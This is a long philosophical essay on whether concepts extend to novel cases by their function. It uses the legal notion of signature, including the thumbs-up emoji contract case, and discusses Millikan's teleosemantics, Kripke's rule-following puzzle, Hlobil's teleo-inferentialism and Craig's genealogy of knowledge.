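# Extending a concept by the function or purpose it served

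## How a concept can meet a case its users never considered

Extending a concept by its function means asking what the concept was for, and applying it to something its past users never had in mind if doing so serves that purpose. Philosophers of language and mind disagree about whether this works and why. Lawyers and legislators have practised it for much longer, since a court has to decide the case before it.

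Here, a concept is what lets a person sort things and think of them as being of a kind. Its extension is the set of things it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the term with the concept "cat", whose extension contains all cats and nothing else. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat has applied the concept in error, because the paper is not in the extension. An account of extension therefore has to allow for differences between the things people apply a concept to and the things in its extension.

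People learn most concepts from paradigm cases, the clear and familiar instances that a parent or teacher points to. A novel case is of a kind that past users of the concept never met or considered. A kitten born tomorrow is not a novel case, because people have met plenty of kittens. With a novel case, everyone may know all there is to know about the thing and still disagree about whether the concept covers it. This differs from a case where someone just lacks information, such as being unsure whether an object is crumpled paper, which a second look can settle.

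### Signatures, typed names and keys

"Signature" is a convenient example because courts have argued for centuries over what counts as one, and still do. The paradigm is a person's own name, handwritten in ink on a document. Such a mark identifies the signer, records the signer's assent to the contents, and makes the signer pause, since taking up a pen reminds most people that they are about to commit themselves. The South Carolina Department of Archives and History's *Electronic Signatures* reproduces the American Bar Association's list of a signature's functions, which includes these three under the names evidence, approval and ceremony.

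The pause that signing creates is easy to overlook. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia observed in 1977 that having to sign makes countless people aware of a transaction's importance, but that nobody ever mentions this benefit in litigation over a signed agreement. In 2024, a judge of the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan quoted the passage in a dissent that relied partly on this function of signatures.

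A signature never strictly required ink or a full name. Courts accepted crosses, initials, pseudonyms and rubber stamps, and in 1935 an English judge admitted a will that the testator had "signed" with a thumbprint, on the ground that a thumbprint was no worse than a cross. The Law Commission of England and Wales adds the example of "Your loving mother", a description that contains no name. One can say either that the extension of "signature" grew with each decision, or that it had always included these marks and the judges only recognised this.

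A name typed at the foot of an email records assent about as well as an ink signature does, provided the sender typed it for that purpose. It identifies the sender poorly on its own, because anyone can type any name, so the recipient relies mostly on the email account for that. It is doubtful that typing a name makes anyone pause. Many mail programs insert the sender's name automatically, and in 2017 a Saskatchewan judge accepted even automatic names as signatures on an acknowledgment of debt.

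A cryptographic key is further from the paradigm. Its owner keeps a secret number, the private key, and software combines this number with a document to compute a string of characters. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the string and that nobody has altered the document since. This ties the mark to a particular text better than ink does. But the check identifies the key, not the person using it, so a thief or an assistant with access to the key can produce a string that passes. Assent is also uncertain, because a company can set its software to sign thousands of documents overnight while nobody reads them. And nothing in the calculation makes anyone pause before signing, unless a designer adds a password or a warning screen to restore that pause.

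A typed name and a key each do at least one of the three jobs of a handwritten name, but neither does all three as well. Resemblance doesn't help much either. A typed name looks like a name and the output of a key looks like noise, yet the key does one of the jobs better than a pen.

### The functional criterion

Under the proposed functional criterion, a new case falls under a concept if including it serves the concept's function. To apply the criterion, one has to identify the function and then ask how treating the new case as an instance would affect that function.

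The function of a concept differs from the function of the things it applies to. Arsenic has no function, but the concept "poison" has an obvious one, which is to help people avoid harm. For "signature" the two functions are close. The concept helps traders and courts pick out the marks they may rely on, and they may rely on those marks because the marks identify the signer, record assent and make the signer pause. So people can discuss the purpose of signatures and the purpose of the concept almost interchangeably, though treating the two as the same would cause trouble with other concepts.

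The United Nations put a version of the criterion into its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national statutes. Its drafters chose what the official guide to the law calls the "functional-equivalent" approach over stretching the notions of "writing", "signature" and "original" to cover computer messages, as some earlier legal texts had done. Under this approach, a legislator lists the purposes of a paper requirement, works out how an electronic message could fulfil them, and gives any message that does so the same legal standing as the paper. The guide lists many functions of a signature, such as proving that a person was at a certain place at a certain time, but the law treats only two as basic: identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content. The method of identification must be as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose of the message,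 so a large transaction may need a more reliable method than a small one.

The guide doesn't list the pause among the functions of a signature, though it does give awareness of the consequences as a reason laws require writing. A later model law (2001) from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, builds on the same principle. It favours no particular technology, so it lets national statutes recognise cryptographic signatures alongside other electronic ones.

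A Canadian dispute over a flax sale shows how the criterion applies when the parties disagree. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), a grain buyer's agent texted a farm's agent a photograph of the first page of a contract and wrote "please confirm flax contract". The farm's agent replied with a thumbs-up emoji. The two businesses had made earlier contracts by text, with replies such as "yup" and "looks good". When the farm later denied that it had to deliver, the buyer sued. A Saskatchewan statute derived from the English Statute of Frauds of 1677 bars courts from enforcing many sales contracts unless the party being sued has signed a note of the agreement. The trial judge found that the emoji was a signature and awarded the buyer $82,200.21. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision two to one, and in July 2025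 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

The majority in the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan reasoned from function. In its view, a signature is a name or other mark that a person makes to convey agreement in a way that identifies them, and the thumbs-up emoji did this when combined with the phone data that came with it. The majority conceded that nobody designed the emoji for signing contracts, but pointed out that the same is true of the letters of the alphabet.

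Justice Barrington-Foote, dissenting, agreed that the parties had a contract and that a typed name can be a signature. But he thought a signature has to be a name or a mark that stands for the person. The word "yes" is neither, however clearly it expresses agreement, and a thumbs-up is only another way of writing "yes". He also objected that the majority's test left out the pause for thought. The majority had answered that attaching a mark and expecting it to bind satisfies any need for solemnity. The dissent seems more persuasive here, because someone can expect to be bound without stopping to think about it, and a thumbs-up takes less thought than most replies.

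### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to function may be claiming any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The semantic claim is that function determines what the term already meant. If this is right, the thumbs-up was a signature from the moment the farm's agent sent it, and the judges discovered that it was. Someone who denied this would be making the same sort of mistake as the person who took the paper for a cat, except that they would be excluding something the term covers rather than including something it doesn't. The majority's description of its decision as applying "well-settled legal principles to a modern set of facts" fits this claim.

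The practical claim is that function shows how people should use the term from now on, even if the old meaning excluded the new case or left it undecided. This claim was enough for the UN model law. Its drafters did not have to show that an encrypted message had always been a signature, only that giving it the same legal effect would serve the same function as the paper rule. The dissent in the emoji case shows how the semantic and practical claims differ. The law of sales might be better if a thumbs-up counted, but Barrington-Foote held that such a change is for the legislature. A legislator could agree with him and still vote for the change.

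The psychological claim is that people classify novel cases by function. Lord Justice Lewison came close to making it in the English case *Hudson v Hathway* (2022), which the Saskatchewan majority quotes, when he remarked that technology had extended what an ordinary person would understand by a signature. Barrington-Foote relied on the opposite kind of observation, that a "natural meaning spontaneously comes to mind" when people read the word. Neither judge had survey evidence. A psychologist could collect some by describing marks that serve different functions and asking people which ones are signatures.

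Each of the three claims can be true or false independently of the others. People might follow function and be wrong about what their own word means, or they might go by looks when they would do better to go by function. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and each connection between them needs its own argument. For instance, if meaning depends on how speakers are disposed to use a word, a finding about ordinary classification would bear directly on the semantic claim. The same finding might show only that ordinary speakers are often mistaken if meaning depends on history.

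### Two theories of function

This leaves the word "function" unexplained. Philosophers of biology have worked on it the longest, and their usual example is the heart. A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping sound and takes up room in the chest. Everyone agrees that pumping is the heart's function and that thumping ordinarily is not, but it is difficult to say why.

Larry Wright gave an influential answer in the 1970s. On his formula, the function of X is Z if and only if two conditions hold:

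- Z is a consequence of X's being there.
- X is there because it does Z.

Pumping passes both tests, since hearts pump and animals have hearts because hearts pump, but thumping passes only the first. The formula has defects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In one counterexample, a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go. The current flows because he is holding on, and he is holding on because the current flows, so the formula makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Wright later accepted the objection and added that the consequence must be some kind of benefit.

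Ruth Millikan made the relevant history more specific. Roughly, an item has what she calls a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exists because they did it. A person's heart has the function of pumping because their ancestors' hearts pumped, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led to more hearts of the same type. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, describe this as a theoretical definition, to be judged by how much it helps to explain about mind and language. Millikan did not offer it as an account of what biologists or anyone else means by "function". Functions in the tradition of Wright and Millikan are called etiological, from the Greek word for cause, because a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind were kept or copied.

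Robert Cummins doubted that a heart is *supposed* to do anything, given that nobody designed it. In 1975 he proposed that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. This is called its causal-role function, and it does not depend on the part's history. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to move oxygen and nutrients. Which capacity matters depends on what the investigator wants to explain, so a researcher who studies how doctors diagnose patients by stethoscope could properly give the heart's thumping a function too.

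The two theories part over malfunction. Take a heart that has gone into spasm and pumps nothing. On Millikan's theory it still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry has not changed, and so there is something it is failing to do. On Cummins's theory a part has a function only if it actually makes the contribution. The heart in spasm contributes nothing to circulation, so it has no pumping function left to fail at. (Wright's original formula runs into a similar problem, since its first condition requires the effect to occur, and later etiological theorists dropped that condition.)

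Some defenders of causal roles reply that biology can do without a notion of malfunction. Others keep the notion by defining a malfunctioning part as one that behaves in a statistically unusual way for its type. This has the awkward result that weak hearts would no longer count as malfunctioning if a disease weakened nearly every heart. The etiological theory needs no such repair, which is its main attraction for anyone who wants to say that a concept, too, can fail to perform its function. However, philosophers dispute which kind of function concepts have.

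There are roughly four views about what determines whether a concept applies to a novel case. According to teleosemantic theories, a representation's content depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it, so selection history has already settled whether the concept applies. In pragmatic genealogy, philosophers reconstruct the practical needs that would lead people to develop a concept, and use those needs to locate the concept's boundary. In conceptual engineering, they evaluate concepts and deliberately revise or replace them, using function as a guide to what a concept should become. On the fourth view, whether the concept applies depends on something other than function, such as a hidden nature that the paradigm cases share.

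## The view that selection history fixes what a concept applies to

If concepts get their content from their history, as hearts get their function on the etiological theory, then that history already determines what each concept applies to, including things nobody has encountered yet. This is the strongest form of the semantic claim, and it belongs to teleosemantics, which Millikan and David Papineau started in the mid-1980s. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the aim was to show how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. Millikan's version is the most useful here because she applied it to a puzzle in which every new case is open to doubt.

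### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the puzzle in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. In the summary by Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone who has only ever worked with numbers below 57 comes to the sum 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. But a "bizarre" sceptic asks how this person can be sure that "plus" did not always mean another function, quus:

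- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57.
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

The two functions agree on every sum the person has ever done. If the person meant quus by "plus" all along, the right answer now is 5. What fact about the person makes 5 the wrong answer?

An instruction that the person took in when learning to add does not answer the sceptic, because it consists of words or images, and the sceptic can ask what the person meant by those. A second instruction explaining how to follow the first raises the same question.

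Perhaps the person means addition because they are disposed to answer 125 and not 5. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and sometimes to "correct" answers that were right. He also objected that some numbers are too long for any brain to take in, so a person has no dispositions about them, although addition applies to numbers of any size. The sceptic wanted to know what the person *should* answer, and a disposition only shows what they would answer.

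The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, this conclusion covers every fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind and social life. Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him. He did not endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out.

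The puzzle extends beyond arithmetic. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of a smitten speaker who says "I love Sarah" for the first time. A sceptic can ask whether the speaker's word "love" had so far meant "quove", where to quove is to love people other than Sarah and to hate Sarah. The sceptic can also ask what makes a kitten born tomorrow the same kind of thing as earlier kittens.

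### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argued that there is a fact about whether someone means plus. She began with the word "should" and proposed that to mean plus is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition, so a wrong answer is a failure to achieve that purpose. People can state a purpose to themselves, but a stated purpose needs interpreting, which leads back to the regress of instructions. The most basic purposes must therefore be unstated. Millikan called these "unexpressed purposes" and took them to be biological purposes, meaning etiological functions like that of the eyeblink reflex.

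Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after females that fly past. He doesn't turn towards the female and follow her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line that will meet her path. The biologists Collett and Land worked out in 1978 how he picks the line. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, roughly 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Since his own acceleration is also constant, the geometry gives a simple rule:

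turn = angle of the image on his retina − one tenth of its speed across the retina ± 180 degrees

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the male hoverfly should turn 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, where 10 is one tenth of the speed and the minus sign gives the direction. He presumably doesn't calculate this. He has an inherited mechanism that produces such turns, and hoverflies have it because the turns brought their ancestors together. Even a blind male, who never turns, has the purpose of following the rule.

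Now suppose that no male in the history of the species ever saw a female whose image crossed his retina, in that same direction, at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then every past successful chase also fits a second rule, which is to turn by the formula unless the image is moving at 500 to 510 degrees per second, and in that case to do nothing. Millikan calls this the quoverfly rule, and it has the same structure as quus. If a male sees an image 60 degrees off centre moving at 505 degrees per second, the hoverfly rule requires him to turn 170.5 degrees, while the quoverfly rule requires him to do nothing.

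Millikan answers that the quoverfly rule fits the past successes but doesn't explain them. Males caught females because they turned by the formula, and the exception for 500 to 510 adds nothing to this explanation. Similarly, she says, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

She then supposes that the mechanism has a blind spot, so that all normal males do nothing when an image moves at 500 to 510 degrees per second. The quoverfly rule now also describes exactly what they are disposed to do. But it still isn't the rule they have the purpose of following, because doing nothing at those speeds never helped an ancestor to reproduce. The males fail to follow the hoverfly rule at those speeds. This is a good reply to Kripke's complaint about dispositions, since it gives a standard that covers cases no ancestor encountered and that every living member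 of the species might fail to meet.

The formula is itself only a means to something further, which Millikan puts as "If you see a female, catch it." Male hoverflies are bad at this. They also chase pebbles and distant birds. One could describe their behaviour more accurately with the rule that they chase anything of about the right apparent size, but chasing pebbles never produced young hoverflies, so Millikan denies that this is their purpose. She thinks language works similarly. People have various ways of telling whether a sentence is true, all of them fallible, and the sentence's truth depends on the distant state of affairs that those methods are for detecting. Chemero, in *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, a 1994 review of her essays, wrote that the hoverfly paper had changed his mind about whether a naturalist could hold such a view of truth. (Whether history really singles out one target,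 for flies or for frogs that snap at them, is a separate dispute.)

### Purposes that no ancestor had

Nobody inherits a mechanism for addition, let alone one for signatures, so Millikan has to show how an animal can acquire a new purpose in its own lifetime. Her example is the rat. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something later refuses anything that tastes the same, but it doesn't avoid food that only looks the same, or the place where it ate. This suggests that rats inherit a mechanism with the narrow function of making them follow the rule "If illness follows eating a substance, don't eat anything with that taste again."

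Suppose a rat eats soap and gets sick. Given the general rule and its illness, this rat should not eat what tastes like soap. Avoiding that taste is now one of its biological purposes, even if no rat before it ever got sick after eating soap. Millikan calls this kind of function derived. The hoverfly's turn of 130 degrees is another example, since it is possible, if unlikely, that no earlier fly was ever in exactly that position.

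A derived purpose doesn't have to do the animal any good. The soap may have been harmless, and an infection may have caused the illness. A rat that learns to avoid corn in this way may starve because corn is the only food, but avoiding corn is still its purpose. Millikan's account differs from the functional criterion in an important way, because the rat's history and experience settle what it should avoid, whether or not avoiding it serves the ultimate purpose of not being poisoned.

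She argues that people must also have a finite stock of inherited rules, probably very abstract ones, for forming concepts from experience. Someone who learns arithmetic applies these rules to their training, which produces a derived purpose that settles what they mean by "plus". Anyone with the same equipment and similar training will mean the same. She leaves psychologists to find out what the rules are. When asked how she knows that the result is plus and not quus, she replies that if everyone meant quus, the word "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would still be the right thing to say.

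That is a fair reply to a sceptic who denies that there is any fact about what people mean, but it is much less help with a disputed case. A judge who wants to know whether a thumbs-up counts as a signature learns from Millikan that something in our evolution and training may have settled the question, but not what the answer is.

### Concepts as abilities to recognise things again

Millikan's later, more specific work on concepts concerns what she calls substances, a term she takes from Aristotle and uses for individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and kinds such as mouse. A person can learn something about any of these on one occasion and use it on another. Someone who slips on ice, for example, will know to be careful next winter. Red squares are not a substance in this sense, because what one learns about one red square doesn't carry over to the next unless it holds of red things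 or squares in general.

To use such knowledge, people have to recognise the substance when they meet it again, although it may look, sound or smell different each time. Knowing that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator won't help a hungry person who doesn't realise that both facts are about the same stuff. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, argued that this ability to reidentify a substance is the core of a substance concept. A person's ways of reidentifying it are all fallible, and none of them defines the concept.

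Millikan distinguishes abilities from dispositions, since someone who can walk will sometimes trip. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. If dispositions fixed what a name applies to, her name "Uncle Albert" would have applied to her father too. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) says the child was wrong by her own standards, not just by those of adults. Similarly, she says that two-year-olds who call lions "kitty" may simply think a lion is a very big house cat, although psychologists have inferred that these children have a wider category than adults do.

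The extension is therefore fixed by "the real extent of the substance that has governed the development" of the ability. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, another planet has a liquid that nobody could tell from water by ordinary means but that is chemically different. Millikan's *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) explains that a person from Earth is thinking of water and not of that liquid because they acquired the ability to recognise water by dealing with the water on Earth. The liquid on the other planet is therefore outside the extension of their concept WATER, even though they would call it water. Ice inside a comet that no one has ever seen is within the extension, because it is the same substance.

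Selection history ties the concept to a particular substance, and the nature of that substance then determines whether the concept applies to new cases. History therefore plays a smaller role here than the hoverfly example might suggest. Millikan's test for a doubtful item is whether it resembles the members of the kind for the same reason that they resemble one another. This test can be applied to the comet's ice without asking whether it would be useful to count it as water.

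Millikan calls a concept equivocal when it isn't definite which of several overlapping substances historically shaped the ability. Her example is the concept of weight before physicists distinguished weight from mass. For someone with that concept, there seems to have been no answer to whether a thing has the same "weight" on the Moon as on Earth.

Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, proposed replacing concepts in many of their roles with "unicepts". A unicept belongs to one person and refers to whatever that person has been using it to collect information about. She thinks adults could not have passed on thousands of definitions to their children without anyone noticing how, and that there is no such thing as "the concept 'knowledge'". If she is right, there is no single shared concept whose purpose we can ask about. Two people who say "cat" refer to the same animals because each has been learning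 about cats, but it is less obvious that there was one thing for everybody to learn about with a word like "freedom".

### The dependence on natural properties

Millikan's argument against the quoverfly rule needs the assumption, which she states in parentheses, that the exception for 500 to 510 degrees per second is an addition to a simpler rule. But whether something is an addition can depend on the vocabulary. Suppose some people have no word for turning by the formula, but have the word "quurn", which means turning by the formula except at 500 to 510 degrees per second, and staying still at those speeds. For them the quoverfly rule is just "quurn", and the ordinary hoverfly rule has an extra clause. If they deleted that clause as idle, they would end up with the quoverfly rule.

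This is a version of a problem from Nelson Goodman. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, so it is hard to say why people should expect the next one to be green. Millikan assumes that green is a natural property and grue an artificial one, and that the plain rule is objectively the simpler of the two. She is addressing Kripke's problem, which is about what meaning consists in, and says she is not trying to solve Goodman's, which is about how people could *know* which properties are natural.

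I don't want the sceptic to win this point too easily.

The sceptic grants all the ordinary facts and asks which of them make it true that someone means plus. The difference between a law of nature and an accidental regularity seems to be one of these ordinary facts. Someone who denies it can no longer explain why a fur lining keeps people warm or why animals have hearts, so their doubt is no longer specifically about meaning. Millikan seems entitled to her assumption in the case of flies.

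A more modest rival to the hoverfly rule has the fly turn by the formula at the speeds his ancestors met, and doesn't specify how he should turn at other speeds. This rival is harder to dismiss because it isn't artificial and it covers every turn that ever led to offspring. Millikan could reply that the restriction explains nothing, just as adding "in the winter" explains nothing when her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined. That reply works at 505 degrees per second, where the geometry is the same as at 490, but less well when a new case differs from the old ones in a way that might have mattered to their success. An emoji that nobody pauses over differs from an ink signature in this way, and many disputed cases differ from earlier ones in the same way.

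David Lewis thought that naturalness could answer Kripke without appeal to history. *Teleo-Inferentialism* (Hlobil 2022) quotes him as writing that quaddition, being less natural, needs something positive in its favour, while "Addition can win by default." On Millikan's view, history is still needed to show that the fly's turns are for catching females and not, say, for attracting predators. But history fixes a rule for new cases only if some ways of going on are more natural than others. Her account should therefore work best for concepts like WATER, which have a sharp natural boundary.

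### Helium, doctors and democracy

Theoretical concepts are harder to explain on this view. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, argues that Millikan's account leaves the content of concepts like "helium" and "electron" indeterminate. Such a concept might refer directly to a kind of stuff, or to whatever fits the scientists' description. If a central part of the description of helium turned out to be false, nothing would be helium on the descriptive reading, whereas on the direct reading helium would exist and chemists would have been wrong about it. Millikan could try to settle this by appealing to what chemists intend, but then she would be explaining one mental content by another, which her naturalism rules out. Burnston concludes that her theory covers fewer concepts than she wants.

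Millikan has a partial answer, because she treats speech as a medium that carries information about substances, much as light does. Most people have a concept of molybdenum only because they have heard of it. But the same question arises for the experts who introduced the word, and they relied on a theory to find molybdenum.

Besides "eternal" kinds such as water, whose members share an inner structure, she recognises historical kinds, whose members are alike because people copied them from one another, because they arose in the same surroundings, or because they served a function that led to more of them. Historical kinds include chairs and social kinds such as doctors. American doctors, for instance, tend to share attitudes to acupuncture because they have had similar training and talk to each other, so it makes sense to study those attitudes.

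Signatures also look like a historical kind. People learned to sign from other people, and they kept doing it because signatures were useful and the law required them. To some extent, a thumbs-up is like a signature for the same reason that signatures are like one another, since in the flax dispute it did the job that "yup" and "looks good" had done in the earlier contracts. But the gesture has its own history as a sign of approval. Millikan accepts that many historical kinds have no sharp boundary and that typical members may shade gradually into borderline cases. If the thumbs-up is a borderline case, the judges in Saskatchewan had no hidden fact to discover about whether it was a signature.

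Democracy and complex numbers raise a more general difficulty, which Karen Neander and Peter Schulte have called the most serious objection to teleological theories of content. On the standard teleosemantic account, a belief can perform its function only if it is true, just as a male hoverfly's turn succeeds only if a female is there. The facts that make the belief true must therefore make a difference to how people fare. It is hard to see how facts about complex numbers could make such a difference, since numbers don't cause anything.

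### Teleo-inferentialism

Hlobil tries to repair this by borrowing from inferentialism, the view that the content of a word or thought depends on which inferences with it are good ones. For example, one may infer from "This country is a democracy" that it holds elections regularly, but not that it is free of domination. Complex numbers pose no special problem, because there are good and bad inferences about them too. Inferentialists such as Robert Brandom trace the standards for good inference to social practice, but Hlobil traces them to biology, in particular to an innate human capacity to learn how to reason with new concepts.

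That capacity can work well or badly. What a person means by "plus" depends on what they would have learned from their training if the capacity had worked without defect. According to Hlobil, a human with ordinary schooling would have learned to add. A human who computes quus after the same lessons has learned addition badly, but a Martian with the same disposition could be computing quus correctly, if that is what healthy Martians learn from such lessons.

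Millikan's rat acquires its new purpose by applying an old rule to new circumstances. Hlobil wants learning to produce functions that are new in a stronger sense, and he compares this to learning manners. People may have an innate capacity to learn social norms, and the function of that capacity is to help them live together. But the capacity to follow a particular norm of politeness has the function of producing acts that accord with that norm. So biology can be the source of the standards without containing a rule for each concept.

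The proposal also relies less on naturalness. Addition doesn't have to be more natural than quus in itself, as long as properly working humans learn addition from the usual lessons. But the proposal then depends on what counts as working properly. Hlobil concedes that a purely non-evaluative description may not be enough to show that learning quus would be a defect. He assumes that naturalists may use evaluative terms such as "defective" without reducing them to anything else. Millikan tried to derive the standard for proper working from the history of selection, so the repair applies more widely partly because it assumes something she set out to explain. Hlobil's account also doesn't require selection, and it could still hold if human reasoning turned out not to be an adaptation.

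Hlobil's theory has two further gaps for novel cases. It explains a concept's role in reasoning but not its extension, and he leaves open whether it can account for how concepts represent things in the world. He also allows that two people with the same training can sometimes rationally mean different things by a word. He doesn't think this happens with "plus", but it could easily happen with "signature". Two judges whose minds work well, and who both learned the word from names in ink, may have acquired concepts that differ on whether a thumbs-up counts as a signature.

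## The view that the need a concept answers shows where its boundary lies

If the same training can leave two judges with different concepts of a signature, settling a disputed case may take something other than training. Pragmatic genealogists look to the needs that would lead people to form the concept. Their main worked example is knowledge, the subject of Edward Craig's 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*.

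Philosophers had long tried to define knowledge by finding conditions that every case of it meets and nothing else does, but each definition seemed to fail when tested against imagined cases. Craig thought that even a successful definition would leave open the important question of why a concept with just those conditions has "enjoyed such widespread use" (quoted in Gardiner, 2015, *Teleologies and the Methodology of Epistemology*). Every language seems to have a word for "know", which suggests that the concept answers some very general need.

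### Good informants

Bernard Williams remarked that philosophers usually think about knowledge as examiners, who already have the right answer and want to check whether another person has it too. An inquirer lacks the answer and has to find someone who has it. For example, someone who needs to know whether a bear went into a nearby cave, but wasn't there to see, might ask a neighbour who was. Queloz (2021) explains in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* that Craig took his cue from Williams's remark.

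Craig imagined a small community, which he called a state of nature. Its members talk face to face, cooperate, differ in their skills and depend on one another for information. He argued that such people would need a concept for marking out good informants. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list the features that make people good informants on a given question:

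- They are as likely to be right as the inquirer's current needs require.
- They are honest.
- They can get the inquirer to believe them.
- The inquirer can reach them here and now.
- The inquirer can understand them.
- The inquirer can tell that they are good informants on this question.

For the last of these, the inquirer needs a visible sign that reliably accompanies being right. If the question is whether a tiger is approaching the village, the fact that a person is sitting at the top of a tree might be such a sign.

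Kusch and McKenna call a person who fits this description a protoknower. Craig held that the list describes typical cases rather than defining the concept, and that the concept stays useful when some of the features are missing. Informants may not have to believe what they say. Queloz gives the example of a competent but creationist schoolteacher, from whom pupils might come to know the theory of evolution.

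A protoknower is not quite a knower, however. In Craig's example, Luigi knows where he buried Mario's body but won't tell anyone. He isn't a protoknower, because he is no use to people who ask. Craig therefore had to explain how a concept that people form to find informants could come to cover someone who refuses to be one.

### How the concept outgrows its first cases

Craig's explanation is a process he called objectivisation. The most primitive concept he could imagine picks out whatever will satisfy its user's needs here and now, given the user's abilities. An animal that can also recognise what will be useful later or somewhere else has more opportunities. Creatures that cooperate have still more, because they can direct one another to things they have no use for themselves. A person who has just eaten can tell a hungry one where the berries are, but only if both have a concept of food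 that doesn't depend on who is hungry.

According to Kusch and McKenna, several developments do the same for protoknowledge. People start to apply the concept to themselves, since anyone who hears the question "Who knows whether the bear is in the cave?" has to consider whether they do. They also begin to recommend informants to others. A recommendation helps only if the informant is good enough for the recipient, who may have much more at stake than the recommender. As the number of possible inquirers grows, the standard rises until an informant has to be reliable enough for almost anyone. People then accept a recommendation itself as a sign, so someone can count as a protoknower without any of the original signs, such as the seat in the tree. When a group acts together, its members stop caring whether each of them can get the information, as long as somebody in the group can.

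By now the concept covers Luigi. He has the information no matter who is asking or whether he talks, and a detective has good reason to tell a colleague that Luigi knows where the body is. The concept also covers good informants whom others fail to recognise. Catherine Elgin objected that tying knowledge to publicly recognisable signs does an injustice to someone like Ramanujan, a brilliant mathematician whose lack of formal training made it hard for his peers to see how good he was. Queloz replies that this objection is fair to raise against protoknowledge but not against knowledge, which no longer depends on those signs.

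Luigi's case also affects how one should apply the functional criterion. Counting Luigi as a knower may not help anyone find an informant, so the criterion seems to exclude him if applied case by case. But a concept that ignores who is asking and why does help, because people can then pass on what they learn about each other without adjusting it for every listener. The need for informants explains the general shape of the concept, and a concept of that shape covers some cases that don't serve the need.

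### Luck, doubt and shifting standards

Hannon (2019), in *What's the point of knowledge?*, calls his version of the approach function-first epistemology. He holds that people use the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants, and he applies this idea to several old puzzles about what counts as knowledge.

One of these puzzles comes from Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a person can have a true and well-supported belief without having knowledge. Turri's *Manifest Failure* constructs such cases by starting with a justified belief, adding bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adding good luck that makes it true after all. For instance, a villager sees a hunter in a convincing bearskin enter the cave and concludes that there is a bear inside. There is one, asleep at the back, but nobody has seen it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier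 Problems*, almost all epistemologists deny that people in such situations have knowledge.

The need for informants suggests why. An inquirer who found out about the bearskin, but not about the sleeping bear, would stop relying on the villager. On Craig's account, the users of protoknowledge can't yet tell luck from reliability, but objectivisation makes inquirers more demanding, so they won't accept an informant who is right by accident.

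But this need doesn't support as fine a boundary as philosophers have looked for. They have asked whether a driver who sees a real barn knows it is a barn if there are fake barns nearby, and whether it matters if someone removed the fakes the day before. Craig observed that freakish cases are rare and take time and effort to detect, so inquirers do better to aim at normal ones. Gardiner suggests that a concept's function can show how precise its boundary has to be. "Adult" needs a fairly sharp boundary because the law uses it to decide who may vote, whereas marketers and social scientists can use "adolescent" without one.

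A second puzzle is the sceptical argument that people know almost nothing because they can never rule out every possibility of error. Hannon replies in *Skepticism* that scepticism is implausible because it goes against the point of judging who knows what. If nobody could qualify as a knower, an inquirer looking for one would never succeed. In *Fallibilism and the value of knowledge*, Hannon (2014) also argues that the need to flag reliable informants supports fallibilism, the view that people can know things without having ruled out all error.

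Queloz, more cautiously, thinks the genealogy shows that the concept must have started out as one that people could satisfy, but leaves open whether it has become stricter since. The sceptic can also reply that "know" may work like "flat". Builders find it useful to call floors flat, although perhaps no floor is perfectly flat. In the same way, people could go on using "know" to pick out good informants even if most of what they said with it was strictly false. Hannon's argument is therefore better as a reason to use a concept with an attainable standard than as evidence of what "know" already means.

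Standards for knowledge also seem to shift. Kusch and McKenna imagine someone with good but inconclusive evidence that Isla was at a party. This person would happily say over lunch where she was, but would hold back in a statement to the police. Hannon and others take such cases to support contextualism, the view that the meaning of "know" depends on the speaker's standards, much as the reference of "I" depends on who is speaking. Yet informants are useful partly because people can recommend them to others. If Isla says that Morven knows the bank is open, a listener who can't tell which standards she applied learns very little.

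John MacFarlane concluded that a claim should be judged by the standards of whoever is assessing it now, which saves people from having to remember old standards. Kusch and McKenna don't side with either view, because they think a genealogy can explain why both are attractive. They seem right about that, but then the need for informants doesn't by itself determine how good someone's evidence has to be.

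### What a genealogy adds to present cases

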